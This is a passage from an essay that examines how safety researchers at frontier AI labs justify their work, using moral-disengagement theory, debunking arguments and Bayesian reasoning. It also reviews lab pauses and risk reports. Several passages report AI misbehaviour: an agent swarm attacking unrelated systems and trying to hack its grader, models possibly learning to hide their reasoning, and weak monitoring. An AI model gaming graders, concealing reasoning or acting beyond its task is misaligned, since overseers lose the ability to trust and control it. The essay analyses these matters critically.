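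Other objections concerned what the job might do to him. He expected to work in what might be an echo chamber and to have a financial stake in the company's success. So he planned to keep in touch with people who held other views, and to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. He had also agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI, but would need approval to write about his own work there. If this arrangement failed, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He did not name a level of danger that would make him leave.

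Excuses of the kind Bandura collected are usually much shorter than Carlsmith's post. Carlsmith set out the case against himself and identified the weak parts of his own argument. But he is a professional philosopher who had been writing about the subject for years, so his post is a better guide to how well someone can defend such a job than to how most people decide to take one.

### What Hubinger and Marks said

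After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two safety researchers who still worked there replied to him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. (Aligning a model means making it behave as its developers intend.)

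Hubinger's worry is about future systems. In an earlier post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most current models to be pretty well aligned. He has also acknowledged possible bias about his employer, calling Anthropic "very good" on the EA Forum but telling readers to take that as they would, since he worked there.

Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, added that senior employees tended to be the most worried. He said developers carry on because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals and because they have commercial incentives. He also said that many staff desperately wanted to slow down, and that he worked on safety at Anthropic because he hoped to make extinction less likely. He probably would not have mentioned commercial incentives if he only wanted to excuse the companies.

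People outside Anthropic make similar estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers commonly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

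### The conduct: three mechanisms

Moral justification, the first of Bandura's eight mechanisms, fits these statements well. Marks works to prevent extinction, and it is hard to think of a worthier purpose. The same purpose can justify jobs unrelated to safety. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Carlsmith was hired to work on, calls commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research and gives the company influence over the industry. On this reasoning, a salesperson who signs up a bank is helping to prevent a catastrophe. That may be true, but the same reasoning would justify almost anything that earned Anthropic money.

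Advantageous comparison fits even better, because the whole argument is a comparison. Askell and colleagues call Anthropic's strategy a "calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Dario Amodei makes a similar comparison with foreign governments. Willison quotes his warning that authoritarian states might build more powerful models than the United States.

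Such comparisons can be relevant or merely flattering. Marta, the missile engineer, feels better when she compares her missile with the bombs of the Second World War, but nobody would drop those bombs today if she resigned. Comparing a careful lab with a careless one is relevant if the careful lab overtakes the other or changes how it behaves. If both carry on as before, the comparison is irrelevant, like an oil company's claim to be cleaner than rivals whose output it doesn't replace.

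Euphemistic labelling depends on who is speaking. Hubinger was blunt, and an Anthropic manager who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' joint letter of July 2026, called what the industry was doing "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Executives seem more guarded. Coxon said that many of them, along with senior researchers, "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and are more fearful in private.

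Anthropic's prospectus, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, is in between. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business, and mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which lets a writer describe a risk without naming anyone who creates it.

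### Who is responsible?

People at the labs often displace responsibility onto the race. A Google engineer commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that competition seemed to force all the labs to do as little as possible about catastrophic risks. An Anthropic engineer wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

Askell and colleagues also appeal to circumstances. They think a wiser and better coordinated civilization would develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure, and that competition limits what Anthropic can do. But they add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." Someone displacing responsibility would say the opposite. It is less clear what taking full responsibility could mean after a catastrophe, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage.

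Diffusion of responsibility is easier to find. In many of the 70 public comments in a July 28 copy of the letter, signers call on governments or the whole industry to act, but hardly any say what they will do differently themselves. One exception was a Google employee who worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. The signers could fairly answer that a shared problem needs a shared solution, and that the letter was an attempt to get one. Diffusion in Bandura's sense makes people feel that nothing is up to them, but a joint demand can give them more power than they had alone.

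Interviews with other AI practitioners suggest that many define their own responsibility narrowly. In 2020, the sociologists Will Orr and Jenny Davis published a study based on 21 interviews in Australia. Their interviewees accepted some responsibility but attributed much of it to others. They saw themselves as mediators between the powerful organizations that set a project's terms, the people who later used the product, and AI systems that could develop beyond their makers' control.

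David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for a 2023 study. Most AI products combine many existing pieces of software, and the engineers often thought preventing harm was a job for whoever handled the software before or after them. This is close to what Bandura called diffusion. The engineers' view can also be partly correct, since someone who writes a general-purpose component may have no way of knowing what others will build with it.

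Safety staff differ from these engineers because their job covers the effects of the whole system. That could make them feel more responsible, but it could also let their colleagues feel less responsible. An engineer who makes models more capable can assume that the safety team will deal with the consequences, much as Elaine, the oil company employee, took comfort from her employer's clean-energy projects. Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention when a product launch was near, and those who raised problems took a considerable personal risk. An engineer who leaves safety to such a team may be relying on people with little power.

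### Consequences and victims

The pattern that most clearly doesn't fit AI labs is disregarding or distorting the consequences. Tobacco executives denied in public that their product killed people, whereas Hubinger, Marks and Carlsmith all say that their industry might kill everyone. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan.

But someone can accept a number without feeling what it means. Carlsmith remembered a dinner at Open Philanthropy with colleagues who funded health programmes in poor countries and felt the weight of deciding which children would live. His own work dealt with risks so broad that he found it easy to lose emotional contact with them. Bandura thought physical distance made harm easier to ignore, and abstraction may have a similar effect.

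Dehumanization does not fit, because the possible victims include the staff themselves and their families. One anonymous Google employee signed the letter hoping that their children could have a full life. The closest thing to an exception comes from outside the safety teams. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the methods that labs use to train AI through trial and error, has said that AI could displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession". Sutton gives less weight to whether people survive, which is almost the opposite of the safety staff's view, but he doesn't deny that people are human.

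Safety staff don't blame the victims either. They blame rival companies, investors and sometimes their own employers. They also don't seem to have attacked their critics, at least in this case. Hubinger told readers that Coxon was correct, and Marks called Coxon's posts very worth reading.

### Reframing, recalibrating and refocusing

Ashforth and Kreiner describe ways in which workers change the meaning of their work, and one of these, reframing, is easy to find at AI labs. Outsiders may see a company building something it thinks could kill everyone, while Anthropic presents this work as the best available way to protect people from the same technology. This reframing contains the whole "better us than them" argument, so it is only as sound as the argument's four premises.

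Carlsmith also recalibrated, by changing the standard of judgment. He wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He then judged Anthropic by what would happen without it in the world as it is. This is not dishonest, since a doctor in a field hospital also has to work below peacetime standards. But a lab that compares itself only with its competitors can get steadily more dangerous and still compare favorably, as long as they get worse too.

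There is little sign of the refocusing that Gusterson found at Livermore, where weapons scientists talked about teamwork and supercomputers. Carlsmith was partly excited about his new job, but he also felt that this was not a game humanity was ready to play. However, Hubinger and Marks were responding to a colleague who had just resigned over the danger, so they wrote about it. On an ordinary day, they may think mostly about an interesting experiment.

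Anthropic also resembles the work groups in Ashforth and Kreiner's model. So many safety researchers have joined the company that Carlsmith worried about groupthink and about people becoming less willing to criticize it. A safety researcher there is among people who think it is normal to fear their employer's product and keep working on it, much as embalmers at a trade meeting are among people who think their job is normal.

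### Is admitting the danger the opposite of disengagement?

Most of Bandura's mechanisms hide the harm or one's own part in it. Someone who writes publicly that her company may help cause human extinction does the opposite. She has kept her moral standard and applies it to her own employer. If she is also right that her work makes the catastrophe less likely, she has no wrongdoing to excuse.

Some critics dismiss these warnings as marketing, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful and valuable. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that this was demonstrably false, since people in the field had such concerns decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Admitting that your company has no plan for controlling its product is also unlikely to help sell it. The prospectus is weaker evidence of candour than Hubinger's voluntary statement,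 because the law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks.

But admitting danger is much easier for a safety researcher than it would have been for a cigarette salesman, who needed cigarettes to be harmless. The "better us than them" argument depends on AI being dangerous, and the greater the danger, the more valuable it is to have careful people at the frontier. Climate specialists at oil companies are in a similar position, since their jobs would make little sense if climate change were harmless.

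So if safety staff deceive themselves, they are more likely to understate how much their own lab adds to the danger of AI, or to exaggerate how much their presence helps, than to play down the danger itself. Carlsmith discussed the first two possibilities at length. Hubinger's and Marks's posts were too short to cover them, although Marks did say that commercial incentives keep the companies going.

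Honesty can become a source of self-respect. A researcher who speaks frankly about the danger can see herself as brave enough to tell the truth, which is what Dutton and her colleagues would call the virtue route to a positive identity. She may then feel less need to do anything else about the danger. An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005, shows how this might happen. Advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Those who had to disclose this conflict of interest exaggerated more than those who kept it secret. Disclosure may have made them feel free to exaggerate, though they may also have expected listeners to discount their advice.

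People can also be frank without changing their company's products much, as Helmut Wakeham was at Philip Morris. But Wakeham was frank only in private, whereas public admissions give voters and governments something to act on.

Whether an admission affects people's decisions is a better test than the admission itself. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent could say what she would do if she came to think it was 40 percent. The higher risk would make safety work more valuable, but it would also make it worse to help a company build the systems. If she would stay in the same job at any figure, her estimate isn't affecting her decision to stay.

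### How much a few statements can show

Carlsmith, Hubinger and Marks are three articulate people at one company, and all three work on safety or on how models should behave. Their public writing is weak evidence about the thousands of people who work at frontier labs. They also knew that colleagues, critics and future employers would read it. Marks's remark that senior staff worry most is an insider's impression rather than a survey finding.

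*Pacing the Frontier* covers many more people but gives less detail about each. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by July 28, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Only about 6 percent left a public comment, and their views varied widely. An OpenAI employee wanted the United States to keep its lead, and a Meta data scientist thought good outcomes were the most likely. A Google researcher thought that pacing AI carelessly could do more harm than good.

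OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories don't include people who thought the letter too weak to sign, who think the danger is imaginary, or who never think about it. Some who didn't sign may simply have needed a well-paid job, like many employees at Livermore.

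Anonymous interviews, like those researchers have done with oil employees, would be more informative. They would need to include engineers who make models more capable, sales staff and people who have left, as well as safety researchers. The most useful interviews would start before people joined, since they could distinguish those who already believed the four premises as students from those who came to believe them after a year of being paid by a lab.

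## Does resembling a rationalization count against an argument?

Suppose researchers interviewed safety staff before and after they joined a frontier lab, and found that most came to believe the "better us than them" argument only after the lab began to pay them. A critic who concluded from this that the argument is false would be committing the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

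Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. The tobacco industry reminded people of this when Western countries considered bans much later, but the history was irrelevant because by then there was overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

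Accepting a claim because its origin is admirable is also a mistake. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the same position had cost her campaign donations, we might admire her courage, but she could still be mistaken. Likewise, neither getting rich at an AI lab nor giving up a fortune to leave one determines whether a researcher's position is correct.

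### When the origin of a belief matters

The origin of a belief can be evidence about whether it is true. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who can't evaluate a position can still trust the computer's move, because they know how its program searches for good moves. In Boudry's view, the history of a belief is irrelevant only if there is rock-solid independent evidence for it. Someone with a proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore the fact that he was drunk when he first believed it. Nobody has a proof of "better us than them", so on Boudry's view the history of that belief is relevant.

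A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of how the person came to hold it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the basic form:

- Some process explains why the person holds the belief.
- That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't tend to lead people to the truth.
- So the person's belief is unjustified.

His examples of off-track influences include self-interest and vanity. He also describes a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and would think the same if her son did the opposite. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, calls a belief insensitive if the person would have held it even if the facts had been different. A safety researcher's belief that her lab does more good than harm is insensitive if she would hold it even if the lab were making a catastrophe more likely.

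A salary isn't enough to show that someone's belief in their work is a rationalization. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't undermine the theory of relativity. Similarly, a job offer may have led a researcher to examine the case for working at a lab, and she may then have found good reasons to accept that case. To debunk her belief, a critic has to show that the money distorted how she judged those reasons.

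Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false. A magic eight-ball is a toy that gives haphazard answers to yes-or-no questions, and Klement notes that it is still right half the time. A belief's source counts against it only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces many more false beliefs than true ones. Self-interest probably isn't anti-reliable. A critic of the labs might point out that employees of many harmful industries have thought they were doing good, but employees of harmless industries think so too, and there are probably far more of them.

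How much a researcher's motives matter also depends on the question. Outsiders can investigate for themselves how close a lab's rivals are. They have much more trouble finding out whether safety staff change any of the lab's decisions, so they often have to take an insider's word for it. If the insider's judgment is biased, they lose much of their reason to believe her.

### How much an insider's word is worth

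A role is justified, in the sense used here, if the person in it makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be. Suppose 95 percent of people in justified roles say somebody worse would do the work if they didn't, and 80 percent of people in unjustified roles say the same. These numbers are invented, but such reasoning seems to be common in both kinds of role, judging by the tobacco, weapons and oil industries.

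An outsider starts by thinking that a particular role is as likely to be justified as not. Then the person in it gives this reason. Out of 100 people in justified roles and 100 in unjustified ones, 95 and 80 would do so, which makes 175 altogether. The chance that this person's role is justified is therefore

**95 / (95 + 80) = 0.54**

Hearing the reason raises the outsider's estimate from 50 percent to about 54 percent. If only 20 percent of people in unjustified roles gave this reason, the estimate would rise to 83 percent.

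An outsider who starts at 50 percent, and assumes that only 20 percent of people in unjustified roles talk like this, would move to 83 percent after hearing a sincere safety researcher. Learning how cigarette chemists and oil executives talk should bring the outsider back to 54 percent, but it gives no reason to go below 50 percent. The comparison removes most of the support that the insiders' sincerity seemed to provide, but it doesn't refute their argument.

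Asking more insiders doesn't help much. Colleagues at one lab have the same employer and often the same friends, so ten of them giving the same reason may provide little more evidence than one. If ten people in similar roles had reached that reason independently, the estimate would rise to about 85 percent.

### Money and motivated reasoning

Many people in unjustified roles are sincere. In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion they want to reach, usually without noticing.

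In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not, compared with 10 of the other 75. But companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the harm, in which case the money did not change anyone's mind. AI labs may likewise hire people who already accept the argument "better us than them".

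Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment published in 1995 by assigning people to sides at random. Pairs of students read the same file on a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, then tried to negotiate a settlement. They also guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When students knew their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $19,000 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000.

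So having a side seems to affect people most while they are reading the evidence. This is a reason to give more weight to the views of people who thought the question through before a lab offered them a job. Joe Carlsmith was glad he had published many of his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic.

A biased person can't easily find the bias by looking inward. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, reviews research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in other people much more than in oneself. People judge others by what they do but judge themselves by how their thinking feels, and biased thinking feels the same as unbiased thinking. They may even take the memory of trying hard to be fair as evidence that they were.

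He compares this with flying a small aircraft at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning without her noticing. If she is worried about her fuel calculation, she needs an oxygen detector, because rechecking the calculation in her head won't help. Psychologists suggest arguing against one's own first opinion, but people who try this sometimes become more convinced they were right. Ballantyne is more hopeful about recusal, in which someone with a possible bias lets another person decide, as journal editors sometimes do.

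### Should safety staff own shares in their lab?

AI labs pay many employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post from September 2024, objected that this applied even to the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. Their shares will probably lose value if they warn of a danger and the company stops, so the post proposed paying them in cash. One reader doubted that the companies had enough cash, and another replied that the proposal covered only some of the staff.

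The sums have grown much larger since then. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, though its value later fell towards $1 trillion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

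When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic in 2025, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when his job was to help decide how its models should behave. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He said he would accept the equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects, but might give it up later if his role or the situation changed. He also said that if only safety staff were expected to give up equity, some good researchers would choose better-paid work on making models more capable.

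Another Anthropic employee said in the discussion that equity hardly affected his decisions. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice himself thinking about his shares. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. He thought his friends and his stable, high-status job influenced him much more than his shares did.

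The research on the blind spot supports the reader, since introspection is poor evidence that someone is unbiased. But if the employee is right about his friends and his status, paying him in cash would remove only a small part of the problem. It would still be worth doing for the few people who decide whether a model is safe to release, because their judgment matters most and a company can change how it pays them much more easily than it can change who their friends are.

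Planning to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict either. Anthropic adds its own money to employees' donations, and Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes "enormous riches" about to reach non-profit organizations. An employee who plans to spend her shares on malaria nets will feel better about wanting the price to rise than one who plans to buy a boat, and she may want it even more.

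### Four better tests

If nearly everyone gives the same reason, outsiders need evidence that people in justified roles are much more likely to provide than people in unjustified ones. Four kinds seem useful:

- They said in advance what would make them stop.
- They changed what they were doing when one of their premises turned out to be false.
- They accepted a serious cost for acting on their reasons.
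- Well-informed people with nothing to gain agree with them.

A condition for stopping has to be clear enough for other people to tell when it has been met. "I would leave if the company stopped caring about safety" is too vague, because an employee can always find some sign that it still cares. "I would leave if the company released a model that had failed its own safety tests" is much better.

A general willingness to stop is also easy to express. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Candidates can guess which answer the company hopes for, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired. One candidate said he had answered honestly that he would not be happy. His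 answer doesn't show that he would oppose stopping, and he may be more trustworthy than a candidate who claimed not to mind.

We can learn far more from what people do when their condition for leaving is met than from their reasons for working there. Suppose a researcher has promised to leave if her lab releases a model that failed its tests, and the lab then releases one. Suppose also that 60 percent of people in justified roles would keep such a promise, but only 10 percent of people in unjustified roles would. The table starts from an even chance that her role is justified and compares the effect of seeing what she does with the effect of hearing her reason for working there.

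| What she does | Share of justified roles | Share of unjustified roles | Chance that hers is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says somebody worse would do the work | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Leaves when the condition is met | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Stays when the condition is met | 40% | 90% | 31% |

If she stays, the chance falls to 40/(40 + 90), or about 31 percent. That is strong but not conclusive evidence against her. She may need her salary, or she may have a good chance of getting the model withdrawn if she stays. These numbers are also invented, and the evidence would be weaker if people in justified roles often had such reasons to stay.

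Many people never state a condition, but their reasons usually imply one. Rotblat, for instance, left the Manhattan Project when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. An AI researcher who says that a reckless rival is just behind her lab should likewise do something different if the rival falls years behind, perhaps leave or press her lab to slow down. If she comes up with a new reason to carry on as before, it is worth asking whether that reason would have persuaded her to take the job.

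A sacrifice, such as the shares Jacob Coxon gave up when he left Anthropic, is good evidence of sincerity. Axios contrasts him with earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably received their shares by then. Forlini thinks giving up the shares protects him from the charge of preaching against AI while making millions from it. But a sacrifice doesn't show that someone is right. People have given up far more for mistaken causes, and Coxon, like Klement's politician, could be brave and wrong.

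Agreement from disinterested experts is better evidence that the argument is true, rather than just sincere, but it is also the hardest to get. Many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for a lab or used to, and others work for non-profits that may receive money from lab employees. Praise for Anthropic from such a non-profit is therefore weaker evidence, though its criticism may be stronger. The best judges would be people who can see inside the labs and whose income doesn't depend on the outcome, and there are few of them.

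### Critics have interests too

Kahane points out that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and would have less to do if people trusted those companies to judge their own safety. He also used to work for one of Anthropic's main competitors.

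None of this shows that he is wrong, just as a salary doesn't show that a safety researcher is wrong. But critics' careers, friendships and reputations depend on their opinions. Someone who turned down a well-paid job at a lab on principle has a strong motive to keep believing that the job was wrong. If committed critics would condemn a lab 95 percent of the time when it was doing harm and 80 percent of the time when it wasn't, their condemnation would raise the estimated chance that it was doing harm from 50 percent to the same 54 percent.

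Critics and insiders are also both likely to exaggerate the other side's bias. In an experiment Ballantyne cites, American and Canadian students thought the US president was more biased by self-interest if they disagreed with his decision to invade Iraq than if they agreed with it. In other experiments, people overestimated how biased others would be. Ballantyne warns that an accusation of bias can "explode in our hands" if the same influence affects the accuser.

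However, insiders usually have more money at stake than critics. Fore reports that Anthropic was offering experienced software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, and shares can be worth much more. Few critics stand to make anything similar from being right. So outsiders have reason to discount what insiders say about their own lab more heavily than what critics say, at least as far as money is concerned, though pride and friendship can bias either side.

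The four tests also apply to critics. A critic can say in advance what would convince her that a lab was doing more good than harm, such as rivals copying its safety measures without speeding up. If she predicts that a particular model will cause a disaster and it doesn't, she can publicly acknowledge the error and lower her estimate of the danger.

Coxon does fairly well on costs, but his remaining shares in OpenAI are harder to interpret. If he had attacked only Anthropic, he might have profited from helping its competitor. But he attacked both companies, so a public backlash against AI would probably lower the value of his shares. People who think warnings of extinction are advertising would instead expect his posts to raise it. Coxon seems to have had this suspicion in mind when he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

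## Have the safety-focused labs acted as their argument requires?

Outsiders can apply the same tests to a company as to the people who work there. The company's record matters to its safety staff too, because "better us than them" is a good reason to join a lab only if that lab is more careful than its rivals and stays that way. A company that builds dangerous AI only because somebody worse would otherwise build it would presumably do four things:

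- Keep its own rules about when to stop, even when stopping is expensive.
- Support laws that bind every company, since these would also slow the reckless rivals it fears.
- Share its safety research with those rivals, because their accidents could harm everyone.
- Push AI forward no faster than it must to keep its influence.

Anthropic makes the argument very explicitly and has made detailed promises, so most of the evidence concerns it.

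### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety fell behind. Anthropic would have judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, but it had at least said in advance when it would pause.

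On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew the commitment. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had quit two weeks earlier, saying his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

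The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on openness. It provides for a safety roadmap, reports on the risks of the company's models, and outside reviews of those reports. These can embarrass a company that takes risks, but they don't require it to stop.

Anthropic's reason for the change follows from the "better us than them" argument, since a careful lab that stops alone gives up its influence. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and no law bound them then either. It says it had hoped its rivals would come to agree about the risks, and they didn't. Sincere people change their plans when an expectation turns out to be false, but people who are rationalizing also tend to find that circumstances have changed just when a promise is becoming hard to keep, so the decision is consistent with either sincerity or rationalization.

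Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. The groups in the mouse experiment broke down in a similar way. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, so anyone trying to hold it to its rules also has to check which version is in force.

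### The pauses of 2026

Seven months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly doing the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, not to stop training them.

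Both companies held back some of their own work that year:

| Company | What it held back | Length | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Two weeks, announced August 18 | It was rewriting its safety rules |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access |
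| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A voluntary step towards a slower pace |
| Anthropic | Using each new frontier model to improve later ones | The first 14 days after training | A voluntary step towards a slower pace |

OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September was a response to a particular failure, and the company changed its methods before resuming. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The pause is good evidence that safety concerns can briefly interrupt the company's most valuable work.

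Anthropic announced its delay on November 30 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop.

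Arithmetic supports part of this complaint. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach the capabilities he fears. Six voluntary waits of 14 days add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add roughly 12 to 18 months. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the law might gain a good part of the time he wanted. Both estimates of the added time are probably too high, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

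A short voluntary wait and a longer legal one are consistent with Anthropic's fear of falling behind. But the pauses weaken the general claim that a company can't stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI stopped for eleven days and is still one of the leading developers. The labs' argument depends heavily on a factual question, which is how long a company could wait before it lost its influence.

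### Published research and METR's review

Both companies publish safety research that their rivals can use. In 2025 they tested each other's models and published the results. That October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own, and put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of a later report. Google and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

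Publishing research also helps a company recruit staff and win customers, so even a lab that cared only about its reputation would have reason to do it. Disclosing failures is harder to explain that way. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several failures that Anthropic described in August 2026. The company had let its grading process influence the written reasoning its models produce before they answer, which could teach them to hide what they are thinking. It had also mistakenly trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and had let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored.

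In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

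This review counts partly in Anthropic's favor, because the company showed its critics evidence that made it look worse. Philip Morris's lawyers had worked hard to prevent that kind of disclosure. But METR's findings also suggest that Anthropic's care has so far contributed less to safety than its staff might hope. If the models are safe mostly because they aren't yet very capable, Anthropic's core work of building more capable models erodes that safety.

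### What the companies asked of governments

OpenAI's position on regulation has varied. Sam Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models. The next year the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from frontier developers, and in 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December 2026 OpenAI too favoured pacing.

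Anthropic has supported more regulation than most of its rivals, but it has also tried to weaken some bills. It asked for changes to SB 1047, and after the legislature made many of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, and Anthropic later endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. That month, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei's view that transparency legislation was the right place to start, although he also said at Davos that regulation should force the industry to slow down.

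In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

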